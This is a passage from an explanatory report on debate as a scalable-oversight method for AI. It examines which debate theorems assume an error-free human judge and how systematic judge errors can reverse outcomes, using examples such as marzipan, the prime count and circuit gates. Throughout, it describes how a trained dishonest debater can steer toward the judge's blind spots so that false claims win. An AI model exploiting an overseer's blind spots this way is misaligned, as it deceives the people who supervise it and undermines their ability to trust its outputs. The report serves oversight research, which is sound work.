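# Which debate theorems need a judge who is right on every question, and which tolerate some error

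## How debate theorems represent a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge decides which argued better, and the verdict serves as the training reward. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Theorems about debate range from the original argument about the complexity class PSPACE to later results on doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate. Each shows that honest debaters do better than dishonest ones under particular rules, and each rests on an assumption about the judge.

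Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so a debater who spots a damaging falsehood gains by exposing it. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than every consideration for every destination, and relies on the fact that two strong opponents chose it. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether that holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

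Training works by self-play, the method behind the Go program AlphaZero. A model debates a copy of itself, and training uses the judge's verdicts to reinforce the winning arguments. As one side gets better at finding flaws, the other has to produce arguments with fewer flaws. Human verdicts are expensive, so developers can train another model to predict them and let it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate or a human judge.

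### Question, machine, oracle

To prove theorems about debate, theorists define its informal parts precisely. Suppose a caterer wants to know whether a menu with 400 ingredients is free of nuts. This yes-or-no question is x. A slow way to answer it is to ask someone knowledgeable about each ingredient and say yes only if all 400 are free of nuts. In the theorems, this procedure is the verifier machine M, and the knowledgeable person is an oracle O, a black box that takes a small question and returns an answer.

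M can be less mechanical than this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher's plan for a meta-analysis of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is M, and one of its instructions is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a particular study has such a flaw is a question for O.

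Debate lets the judge avoid working through all of M. Suppose Alice claims that the menu is free of nuts, and Bob names one ingredient that he says contains them. The judge rules only on that ingredient, answering one question instead of 400.

A debate should reach the same answer as the longer process it replaces, and theorists split this requirement into two properties. Completeness means that the honest side can win when the claim is true, and soundness means that no strategy can make a false claim win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a true claim, honestly defended, to win with probability at least c, which is above one half, and a false claim facing an honest opponent to win with probability at most s, which is below one half. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between c and s. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, their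 protocols reach c = 1 and s = 0.

With a judge who knows every ingredient, the menu debate has both properties. If there are no nuts, Bob has nothing to name. If there are some, he names the ingredient and wins, provided that he can find it. (Prover-estimator debate exists because sometimes he cannot.)

### No room for a mistake

Completeness and soundness both refer to whether a claim is true, which in the theorems is determined by O's answers. Formally, a problem is the set of questions whose answer is yes, and a question x belongs to the set exactly when M, using O's answers, outputs yes. For example, an ingredient is free of nuts if O answers that it is. O cannot be wrong about this, because the mathematics contains no separate list of ingredients to check its answer against.

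For their 2018 theorem, Irving and colleagues start with a problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. They then choose a judge whose verdicts fit the problem. They acknowledge that their model simplifies judges by treating them as "limited but free of error".

In the caffeine example, suppose debater A puts the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in some study at 3/4, and debater B objects. The protocol sends the question to human raters. A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, whether or not the study is flawed. The debaters also have access to O, which in practice means that they predict what people would say. So an honest debater, in the theorem's sense, is a good forecaster of human judgment.

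Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras end their paper with the open question of what would happen if the oracle O, which represents human judgment, were wrong on some subset of questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) leaves systematic errors in human input to future protocols. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which improves on that protocol, notes that all earlier theoretical work on debate modelled human judgment as a black-box oracle, and its own theorem does the same.

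A proof can allow for a human checker who makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a simpler setting than debate, in which a person questions one language model with no opposing debater. Its main theorem assumes a bound on how often a check lets a false claim through and another on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Given these bounds, the probability that the person ever accepts a false claim is at most a chosen small value, whatever the model does. But the bounds must hold in every round, even if the model steers the conversation towards checks that people do badly. The paper's simulations used a second language model as the checker, so they do not estimate how reliable a person would be.

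### What the theorem promises about real people

O∗ is the ideal judge, who gives the answers we would want, and H is the actual judge, who gives the answers real people give. A judge error is a question on which the two differ. The oracle in a theorem can be anything that fits the formal description, including H. With H as the oracle, the theorem guarantees that debate finds M(H), the conclusion M would reach from H's answers. The theorem does not establish whether M(H) equals M(O∗), the conclusion M would reach from the ideal answers.

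Suppose the menu includes a cake with marzipan, which is almond paste, and the judge believes that marzipan is only sugar. Bob names the marzipan, the judge rules against him, Alice wins, and the guest eats almonds. The debate still reached the same verdict that this judge would have reached by answering all 400 questions. If the judge instead thinks that nutmeg, which is a seed, is a nut, Bob can get a safe menu rejected by pointing to the nutmeg. The marzipan error breaks soundness and the nutmeg error breaks completeness when the verdicts are measured against the facts, but both properties hold when they are measured against H.

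Irving (2025), writing for the UK AI Security Institute in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, divides the problem in the same way. One assumption is that M, run in full with human answers, would give a safe result. The protocol's only job is then to skip steps. Put like that, the first assumption is a heavy one, because M has to cope with every kind of error that H makes. (It also has to be a good procedure to begin with. A list of 400 ingredients that omits the frying oil fails even with an ideal judge.)

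How M can correct for the judge's errors depends on whether they are noise or systematic. Noise varies each time a question is asked. If a tired judge misreads labels and gets each ingredient right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of eleven independent answers is right about 92 per cent of the time. Systematic errors stay the same, so a judge who is wrong about marzipan gives the same wrong answer all eleven times. The way around this is to ask different questions, such as what marzipan consists of and whether almonds are nuts. M's designer has to build in a way to do this without knowing in advance that the judge is wrong about marzipan.

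The theorems that allow for noise treat each answer as an independent random draw. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, state that this includes repeats of the same question. A person remembers what she said a minute ago, so in practice repeating a question means asking other people, and the result then depends on which mistakes they share. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A vote helps when only a minority makes the mistake. If 60 per cent of people think marzipan is free of nuts, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. *Confirmation bias* (2026), a talk at the AAAI conference, observes that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in this kind of oversight.

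### Four assumptions, from strong to weak

The most demanding assumption that would justify trusting a debate verdict is **worst-case correctness**, which means that H agrees with O∗ on every question that a debater can bring about. The caterer's judge would have to know about marzipan and nutmeg, and also frangipane, gianduja and orgeat, since a debater may raise an ingredient because few people have heard of it. The judge doesn't need to know anything about wine if no debate can lead to a question about it. Under this assumption M(H) and M(O∗) coincide, so the theorem provides the full guarantee wanted from it.

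A judge who is **right up to noise** may get any ingredient wrong on a given occasion but is more likely right than wrong about each one, by some fixed margin. Repeated asking then restores worst-case correctness to any desired accuracy, but it requires more verdicts, and halving the margin roughly quadruples the number needed. The assumption still rules out any ingredient, however obscure, that most people get wrong.

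The remaining two assumptions permit that but limit how often it happens, each over a different distribution of questions. The induced distribution consists of the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have trained to win. A judge with a **small error rate on the induced distribution** is wrong about few of the ingredients that come up in actual debates. The natural distribution consists of the questions people ordinarily receive, or those in a test set. A judge with a **small error rate on a natural distribution** is wrong about few of the ingredients in, say, a shelf of cookbooks.

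The cookbook figure is far easier to obtain, but it can be almost worthless as a guide to the judge's accuracy in debates. Suppose the judge is wrong about one ingredient in 500, an accuracy of 99.8 per cent, and always errs by mistaking something harmless for a nut. If the misjudged ingredients are scattered at random, a safe menu of 400 ingredients contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (499/500)^400, or about 55 per cent. Bob needs only one, and if he has trained against this judge, he knows which to pick. On safe menus, the judge would then be wrong in about 55 per cent of debates, despite an error rate of 0.2 per cent in the cookbooks.

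In general, if debaters raise each question at most K times as often as it occurs naturally, a judge with an error rate of ε on naturally occurring questions has an error rate of at most Kε on the questions they raise. In the menu debate, K is at least 275. The rules of debate don't keep K small, and the reward for winning increases it. Irving describes the same problem without numbers, saying that debaters might concentrate their questions on an alien distribution that lies mostly within the small region where people make mistakes.

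There is a little evidence that debate concentrates a judge's errors where the judge is weak. In a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels instead, one honest and one lying, and both had to commit to a digit in advance, the right digit won 88.9 per cent of the time. With random pixels, the errors were spread somewhat randomly over the digits, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this came from a quirk of their rules, which let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, and a toy classifier is very different from a person. But a debater can exploit a judge's weakness whether it comes from psychology or from the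 rules. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about research done by AI agents, that optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

A low error rate on the induced distribution is more informative, and developers can at least see which questions are in that distribution by watching the trained debaters. But it can miss mistakes that help one debater, because these are recorded only if the other debater still raises them. If Bob has trained against the judge who takes marzipan for sugar, he has learned that challenging the marzipan never wins, so he may challenge the flour instead. The judge then correctly answers every question she receives, and her measured error rate is zero even though the guest is served marzipan.

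Neither of the two error-rate assumptions implies the other. A judge could be poor on cookbooks and excellent on the few ingredients that debaters dispute. The natural distribution comes last because we can infer the least about the verdicts from a bound on the judge's error over it.

### An average over menus and an average over ingredients

A different pair of averages causes more confusion in the literature, partly because of the notation. One is an average over the top-level questions x, and the other is over the small questions that reach the judge.

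In the prover-estimator theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a main question x from a distribution μ and show that, under their conditions, a suitably trained debater answers it correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. The theorem treats the judge's answer to the last remaining subquestion as true. Irving's candidate assumption about human error is that the human H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of subquestions x drawn from μ. The two use the same letters for unrelated quantities, so the theorem does not show that debate tolerates a judge who errs on a fraction ε of questions.

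*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument a developer might make that a debate-trained system is safe to use. It treats the system's errors separately from the judge's. It defines ε as the share of the system's answers that are wrong, and makes a separate assumption of "good human input", meaning that human answers reward correct behaviour reliably enough over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries.

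Li and colleagues remove the average over x but leave the other average unchanged. For problems their protocol can handle, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed this only for most questions. In the example, the guarantee now covers every menu, but the judge must still be right about every ingredient the debaters ask her about.

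## The original PSPACE argument: one systematic mistake can reverse the answer

In their 2018 theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm O, which reads the question and the whole exchange and outputs a single bit for who wins. (They call it H, which elsewhere stands for real people.) O must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have no limit on computation. O is right by definition, but a single systematic mistake by a real judge can sometimes reverse the result.

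### How debate reaches PSPACE

Without any debate, O answers the question q by itself, and the problems it can settle this way make up the class P. An AI system can help by giving O a piece of evidence, x, to check. For example, few people can tell at a glance whether 8,633 is prime, but anyone shown 89 × 97 can check the multiplication. Logicians write ∃x O(q, x), "there exists an x that O accepts", and the problems of this form make up the class NP.

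With two AI systems, Alice offers x and Bob replies with y. Alice wins if some x stands up to every y, that is, if ∃x ∀y O(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". Each further turn adds a quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of q, the problems that debate can solve are exactly those in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of training AI, with supervised learning corresponding to P, reinforcement learning to NP, and two-player games to the classes above NP.

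Theorem 1 of their paper states that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps solves it. The proof uses a textbook result that turns every PSPACE problem into a formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … O(q, x₀, x₁, …), where q is the question and O is the judge. The formula is true exactly when the answer is yes. Alice picks the values after each ∃, and Bob picks those after each ∀. If the formula is true, Alice has a winning strategy, meaning an opening move and a reply to whatever Bob plays that together ensure O rules for her. If the formula is false, Bob has a winning strategy.

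In Go, for example, two strong players can settle whether a position is a win for Black by playing it out. A novice who knows the rules can then count the score, even though the reason Black wins depends on a vast tree of games that nobody played.

Irving and colleagues warn that "these complexity class arguments are analogies only", since they don't expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE. They infer from the theorem that the judge's feedback need not be the bottleneck, and that beyond some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' capacity limits debate. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

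We can't use the theorem to find that threshold, because its judge is chosen to fit the problem, whereas in practice we start with people and their existing beliefs. The theorem also has no error rate that we could compare with a measured one.

### Counting primes with one blind spot

The 2018 paper gives the example of counting the primes up to 2^n. The judge can test any single number quickly, but there are 2^n of them, and the best known algorithm takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. In the debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge tests. Apart from that one test, the judge only adds and subtracts.

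Take the numbers from 0 to 1,023, which include 172 primes. Suppose that the judge is right about every number except 91, which she believes to be prime. (It looks prime, but it is 7 × 13.) Alice claims 173. At each halving she gives the true count for the half without 91 and puts the surplus in the other:

| Interval | Primes in it | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,023 | 172 | 173 |
| 0–511 | 97 | 98 |
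| 0–255 | 54 | 55 |
| 0–127 | 31 | 32 |
| 64–127 | 13 | 14 |
| 64–95 | 6 | 7 |
| 80–95 | 2 | 3 |
| 88–95 | 1 | 2 |
| 88–91 | 1 | 2 |
| 90–91 | 0 | 1 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

If Bob ever challenges the true half, he loses, because all of Alice's later claims are true. If he challenges the false half each time, he reaches 91 after ten halvings. The judge wrongly declares 91 prime, so Alice wins, even though the judge is right about 1,023 of the 1,024 numbers.

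Alice also loses if she answers honestly. Suppose she says 172 and gives true counts throughout. Bob challenges whichever half contains 91 until only 91 is left. Alice says it is not prime, the judge disagrees, and Bob wins. The judge's one error about 91 therefore breaks both soundness and completeness. As in the marzipan example, the debate still reaches the answer this judge would have reached by testing all 1,024 numbers, which is 173.

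Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the judge also believes that 2 is not prime, her total is the correct 172, and a debater who defends 172 can win. But he wins only by claiming one prime too many around 91 and one too few around 2. An opponent who gave the true counts would lose. Training would then produce the right answer but also teach debaters to support it with false counts.

A larger range lowers the judge's error rate but doesn't make the debate any safer. If the range is the first 2^20 numbers and the judge is wrong only about the number 91, the error rate is less than one in a million, but ten more halvings still lead the debaters to 91.

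A simple repair here is to let Bob make one more move and say "7 × 13". A judge who can multiply will then see her mistake. This works because every composite number has factors, so Bob can always follow the question she gets wrong with one she can get right.

### How many wrong endings it takes

The prime count might be unusually fragile, so the calculation below compares it with other debates. The calculation is original to this report.

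Suppose a debate lasts 20 rounds. In each round one debater chooses between two statements, and Alice and Bob alternate, starting with Alice. There are then 2^20 (1,048,576) possible endings, and the judge has a fixed verdict for each. Alice's turns are OR moves, because she needs only one of her two options to lead to a win. Bob's are AND moves, because Alice has to be able to win whichever option he chooses. A complete strategy for Alice fixes one choice at each of her turns and prepares for both of Bob's possible replies, so it covers 2^10 (1,024) endings. A complete strategy for Bob also covers 1,024 endings.

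We can call a debate strict if Alice's claim is true but she has only one right statement at each turn. Alice should win at exactly 1,024 endings, and Bob should win at all the others. If the judge gets even one of those 1,024 wrong, Bob can steer the debate to it and win. The prime-counting debate is strict because Alice's total of 172 is correct only if all 1,024 numbers are as she says.

In a lenient debate, the correct verdict at every ending is for Alice. One wrong verdict doesn't force her to lose, because she can avoid the ending where it occurs. To guarantee a win, Bob needs a strategy that leads to a wrong verdict however Alice plays, which requires at least 1,024 errors by the judge.

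In any 20-round debate of this kind, 1,024 wrong verdicts are enough to reverse the result if they cover every ending that can follow from one complete strategy of the player who should lose. That is just under 0.1 per cent of the endings. So even if we know that a judge is right on 99.9 per cent of them, we have no guarantee of the right result in any such debate, even the most error-tolerant.

In practice, nobody chooses where a judge's errors fall. Suppose instead that each ending independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being misjudged, and that the errors are systematic, so the debaters can learn where they are. In the strict debate, the judge is right on all 1,024 of Alice's endings with probability 0.999^1024, or about 36 per cent, so the wrong side wins about 64 per cent of such debates. For the wrong side to win only 5 per cent of them, the judge could be wrong on only about one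 ending in 20,000, or about one in 20 million with 40 rounds instead of 20.

In the lenient debate the errors die out. Bob makes the last move, and the chance that at least one of his two final options carries a wrong verdict is about 0.2 per cent. Just before that, Alice chooses between two such positions, and errors can hurt her only if both contain a wrong verdict, a chance of about four in a million. Bob's previous choice doubles this chance and Alice's choice before that squares the result, so four rounds from the end it is below one in ten billion. Repeating the calculation for a long lenient debate shows that this happens whenever the rate of scattered errors is below (3 − √5)/2, or about 38 per cent.

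How much judge error a debate tolerates depends on the particular answer as well as on the topic. Suppose Alice claims that a buffet of 50 dishes includes at least one without nuts. If 40 dishes are free of nuts, the judge can be wrong about one of them and she still has 39 others. But if every dish contains nuts, and the only nut ingredient in one cake is marzipan, a judge who mistakes marzipan for sugar will wrongly declare Alice the winner because of that one mistake.

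Real errors also come in clusters. A judge who is wrong about marzipan is wrong at every ending that depends on it. If the two options at each choice always share their errors, the error rate stays the same all the way up the tree. This helps in the strict debate, but in the lenient debate it removes Alice's protection, because ten lines of argument that rest on the same misunderstood fact protect her no better than one.

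### Minimax pathology

Researchers on game-playing programs found a similar growth of errors around 1980. A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it uses the minimax procedure, which looks some moves ahead, scores the positions there by a rule of thumb and works backwards, assuming that both sides play their best. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that looking further ahead could make the choice of move worse, although almost everyone had believed that it improved the choice. He called this effect pathology.

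His example was a game that Judea Pearl had invented for other purposes. The players start with a board of randomly placed ones and zeros and take turns cutting it in half and throwing one half away, much as Alice and Bob do with intervals. The last remaining square decides who wins. Deeper search led to worse moves in the larger games, even though the scores became much more accurate towards the end. The paper also cites a theorem of Nau's about such games, in which each final square independently has the same probability of favouring the player who moves last. In a long game, that player almost always has a forced win if the probability is above 0.382, and almost never has one if it is below. This is the same 38 per cent threshold as in the lenient debate, where Bob moves last and only the judge's errors favour him.

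Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared Pearl's game with one in which neighbouring positions have similar strength. He simulated 3,200 games for each setting. With five options per turn and seven moves left, a program playing Pearl's game chose correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when it looked one move ahead, but only 53.8 per cent when it looked five ahead. In the game with similar neighbours, the same change raised the figure from 96.9 to 99.8 per cent. Nau also reports Pearl's result that, for a certain class of games, deeper search avoids this loss of accuracy only if the scoring error falls by more than half with each additional level.

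If we think of the judge as the scoring rule, Pearl's condition suggests that each added round of debate should lead to questions the judge answers more reliably, by enough to outweigh the debaters' additional chances to exploit her. The comparison is loose, because a program uses its scores to choose one move, whereas a judge's verdict ends the game. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that breaking an argument into smaller pieces always helps.

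Pathology is rare in real games, and the explanations for this give some hope for debate. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a 1985 paper that appeared online much later, tested one of them in Pearl's game. He let the program recognise some forced wins before the end, so that a few positions in the middle of the tree had exact values. The improved program did not get worse with depth in any setting where the plain one did. The counterpart in a debate would be intermediate points that the judge can settle with certainty. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) gives another explanation. If each move changes a position only a little, positions far down the tree tend to be clearly won or clearly lost, and a scoring rule seldom confuses the two. The scoring rule's errors then fall enough to offset the growth in error from minimax.

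Games also vary in how many moves are fatal. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured this in chess with the critical rate, the share of alternatives to the best move that throw away a won position. They evaluated a sample of positions with a strong chess program and found a rate above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 per cent of them. Later in the game, most rates were close to either 0, where no move is wrong, or 1, where every move but the best one loses. If arguments resemble chess in this respect, a single debate may include some stretches where almost any mistake is fatal and others where almost any move is safe. Nobody appears to have measured a critical rate for arguments.

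### Why noise doesn't build up

The errors discussed so far are systematic. They exist before the debate starts, so a debater can steer toward them. Random errors are much less harmful, because the judge rules on only one ending per debate. Suppose she rules correctly on every ending with probability at least 1 − ε, and whether she errs is determined at random only after the last statement. The honest side can then play the strategy that would win before a perfect judge. Whatever the opponent does, the debate reaches an ending that the honest side deserves to win, and the judge rules correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If the judge takes 91 for a prime one time in ten, at random, Alice's claim of 173 wins at most one debate in ten against a competent Bob.

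When a judge's mistakes are random, a debate can be more accurate than the long procedure it replaces. Suppose a judge has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a mistake on each number she tests. If she tests all 1,024 numbers once, the chance of at least one mistake is about 64 per cent. In the debate she tests only one number, so the chance of a mistake is 0.1 per cent.

This result holds only under two conditions. First, the error rate ε has to hold even for the final question on which the judge is least reliable, because a dishonest debater will steer the debate there. Second, the debaters must not be able to predict her errors. If they can tell from her early reactions that she will mistake 91 for a prime that day, the error is systematic throughout that debate.

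### Few bits read, many that matter

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent theorem about how little of a debate the judge needs to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length n, written O(log n). They estimate that a judge would need to read around 20 bits for a question of a million bits.

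The method is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates would compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one gate whose output, he says, doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge looks up the values Alice claims for that gate's output and two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits for Bob's pointer and three bits for the check, which comes to about 23 bits for a million gates.

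The same technique reduces the judge's work. If judging a debate takes a long computation, Alice writes out that computation too, and Bob challenges one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that little further improvement is possible. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random which bits to read saves her at most about three.

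They take the result as support for debate as a practical way to supervise AI. It does show that a judge's workload can be tiny, but her verdict could depend on many more bits than she reads in one debate. Each bit she reads can determine where she looks next, so with ℓ bits there are up to 2^ℓ places where she might look. For ℓ = 20 that is about a million, and for ℓ proportional to log n it is a polynomial in n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this fact in their proofs, and it also matters when judges make mistakes.

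Suppose the judge accepts a wrong output at one gate. Alice can write true values up to that gate, a false value there, and then whatever correctly follows from the false value. Every other gate passes inspection, so Bob has nothing else to challenge. If the final answer depends on that gate, Alice wins with a false answer. If the judge instead rejects a correct output there, Bob can beat an honest Alice by pointing to that gate. The judge reads 23 bits in both cases, but she has to be reliable at a million gates unless the protocol spreads each lie over much of the transcript, as probabilistically checkable debates do.

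### Checking a gate and checking a sentence

For a computer circuit, it is reasonable to assume reliability at a million gates, because the same few rules cover the whole circuit. The rule for a two-input gate is a table with four rows. Two people who disagree about a gate can look at its rule, and a program can check all million gates in a moment. The inputs and outputs are ones and zeros, whose meaning doesn't change from one gate to the next.

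Words can change meaning within an argument. Suppose a caterer asks whether a satay sauce contains nuts because a guest has an allergy. Alice argues that the sauce contains peanuts, that peanuts are legumes, that legumes are not nuts, and that the sauce is therefore free of nuts. A botanist would accept each step, and so might a judge who sees them one at a time, but peanuts count as nuts in the sense the caterer meant. No single line contains the error, so a judge who rules on one line can miss it. Bob can object that "nut" has two meanings here, but the judge then has to decide which one matters, and can't do that by checking a four-row table.

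Irving and colleagues discuss a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in an area of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that a particular lemma contains the first mistake, which commits her to that location, so she can't switch to another lemma if she loses the point. The debate then narrows to one inference. The judge learns that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are both unique. The judge can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy. They ask whether people are good at checking sentences with words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a logical-looking statement with a hidden flaw that the opponent fails to point out.

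Some judgements are also hard to break into parts. When pieces of evidence simply add together, Alice can state the total and Bob can challenge one piece, as in the prime count. Irving and colleagues doubt that this works when people combine evidence in ways that nobody can write down as a rule. And because a debate follows a single line of argument, it can end on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Bob could answer the judge's belief about 91 by giving its factors, but he may have no equally simple reply to a belief about whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open problems include questions to human judges about values, and judges whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

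### When the judge runs out of time

A judge can also reach a wrong verdict without any false beliefs. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple game in which the world is a long list of features and the answer depends on some of them. Two debaters each give an answer, then take turns revealing features. They reveal them truthfully because the judge could verify any claim. After each side has revealed N features, the judge calculates the expected answer by the rules of probability and rewards the debater whose answer was closer to it. Her only simplification is to treat the evidence as if nobody had selected it.

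If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate leads to the truth, because either debater alone can reveal them all. With N + 1 features, this is no longer guaranteed. In the worst case the error is as large as possible, and for some questions the average error over all possible worlds is half the scale. In the menu example, an honest debater who wants to prove that 400 ingredients are free of nuts would have to reveal all 400 himself, while his opponent reveals irrelevant facts. A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely solution, which forces the other side to use a turn to answer it.

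The protocols of Irving and colleagues avoid this because Alice can claim that the whole menu is safe and Bob has to name the exception. Kovařík and Carey consider such sweeping claims critical to the success of debate and leave them out only to keep their model simple. Their paper also includes a case in which a judge's mistakes matter less. Each argument is independent evidence, and the judge adds up the weights on a logarithmic scale. If she gives one argument too much weight, her total is off by only that amount, although a debater can still choose all N of his arguments from those she overrates.

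Kovařík and Carey leave for future work the question of how far debate degrades as a real judge departs from the ideal one, though they suggest modelling a biased judge as someone who starts from the wrong probabilities. They also offer a practical warning sign: if the debaters' rewards in their game change a lot when they swap speaking order, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. That test would not detect the judge who thinks 91 is prime, because the debater who defends 173 wins whether he speaks first or second.

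## Doubly-efficient debate: noise is allowed, but a debater's own argument brings back the worst case

The PSPACE argument gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and the honest one may need it. Bob has to count the primes himself to know which half of a range contains the false count, and for the hardest problems in PSPACE the honest strategy can take exponentially many steps. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater to polynomial time, not much more than running M would take, but put no limit on the dishonest debater's computation. The judge also has less to do, because she checks only one disputed step, however long M runs.

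The tradeoff is that the result covers a smaller class of problems, because M must now be a procedure that a patient person could follow from beginning to end. The paper's motivating example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Lawyers could check every passage, but a developer can't pay for that each time a model in training drafts a contract. If two AI systems compete over where the faults are, the lawyers need to read only a few sentences.

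The competition between the debaters matters because M consults people. Complexity theorists have methods that let a single untrusted prover convince a weak verifier, but those methods need the exact code of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems behind them fail once a computation can consult a black box such as human judgment, whose code nobody has.

### Pointing to one step

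Theorem 5.3 applies cross-examination to the procedure M. Alice writes a transcript with one entry for each of M's T steps, and the judge checks only the entry that Bob disputes, asking O a question if that step requires one. If O always gives the same answer to the same question, an honest debater always wins and needs time proportional to T log T. The judge's time grows only with log T and the length of a question, and she needs a constant number of answers from O.

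Cross-examination relies on separate copies of each debater that can't communicate. Suppose line 212 of Alice's transcript lists almond flour and declares it free of nuts. Once Bob challenges line 212, Alice would want to tell the judge that it lists rice flour. But the judge can ask a copy of Alice that hasn't seen Bob's challenge and so doesn't know which line to lie about. With a language model, making such a copy only requires removing the earlier messages from its context.

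The protocol in Theorem 5.1 doesn't use copies. Alice gives the complete state of M halfway through its run, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they continue as in the prime count. The judge must read every state Alice gives, so the judge's time grows with the amount of memory M uses.

Fixing M in advance limits the questions on which a judge's mistakes matter. Suppose H agrees with O∗ on every query M makes when it receives the ideal answers. M then takes the same steps with H's answers, so M(H) equals M(O∗), and the debate finds that value. H can be wrong about everything else. For a menu of 400 ingredients, the judge must still be right on all 400 questions, which is worst-case correctness over that set, but Bob can't confuse the judge with gianduja if the menu contains none. In the strict 20-round debate, the judge needed 1,024 correct verdicts, and that number doubles with every two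 further rounds.

The honest debaters must also be able to write the transcript. Li and colleagues consider procedures that repeatedly split each claim into q smaller claims, for d levels. For these procedures, doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer from the judge, but the debaters' time grows as q^d. With 99 papers behind every claim and five levels, that is about 9.5 billion entries. Debaters who can't work through the whole tree may be unable to find a flaw they know must exist, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

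### A judge who doesn't always give the same answer

People disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so Theorem 6.2 lets O answer each question at random, with a probability of answering yes that depends on the question. In the caffeine meta-analysis, for instance, readers will disagree about whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The plan also keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, then combines the results statistically.

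For each step of the plan, the protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice states a probability p̂ that the next entry in the transcript is 1, given the entries so far.
2. The debaters draw a random number z between 0 and 1 together. A copy of Bob supplies one number, a copy of Alice supplies another, and z is the fractional part of their sum. The entry is 1 if z is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
3. Bob may abort the debate if he thinks that Alice has departed from the protocol, for instance by stating a wrong p̂.
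4. If he aborts, the judge collects r independent answers to the disputed question. Bob wins if the share of yes answers differs from p̂ by at least a set tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins.
5. If Bob never aborts, Alice wins when the last entry is 1 and loses when it is 0.

Suppose Alice says that a reader would find a clear flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4. If the random draw z is 0.41, which is below 3/4, the debate continues without the study, whereas a draw of 0.9 would keep it in. If Alice could draw z alone, she could state the correct probability every time and still exclude every study she dislikes. But z is made from two numbers, each from a copy that hasn't seen the other number, so z is fair as long as one debater is honest.

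The honest side doesn't always win, because M itself can reach the wrong conclusion from an unlucky set of human answers. The theorem requires M to accept a true claim with probability above 2/3 and a false one with probability below 1/3. Honest debaters then win with probability at least 3/5. A developer could raise this to 95 per cent by repeating the debate about 65 times and taking the majority outcome.

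### The largest gap, not the average

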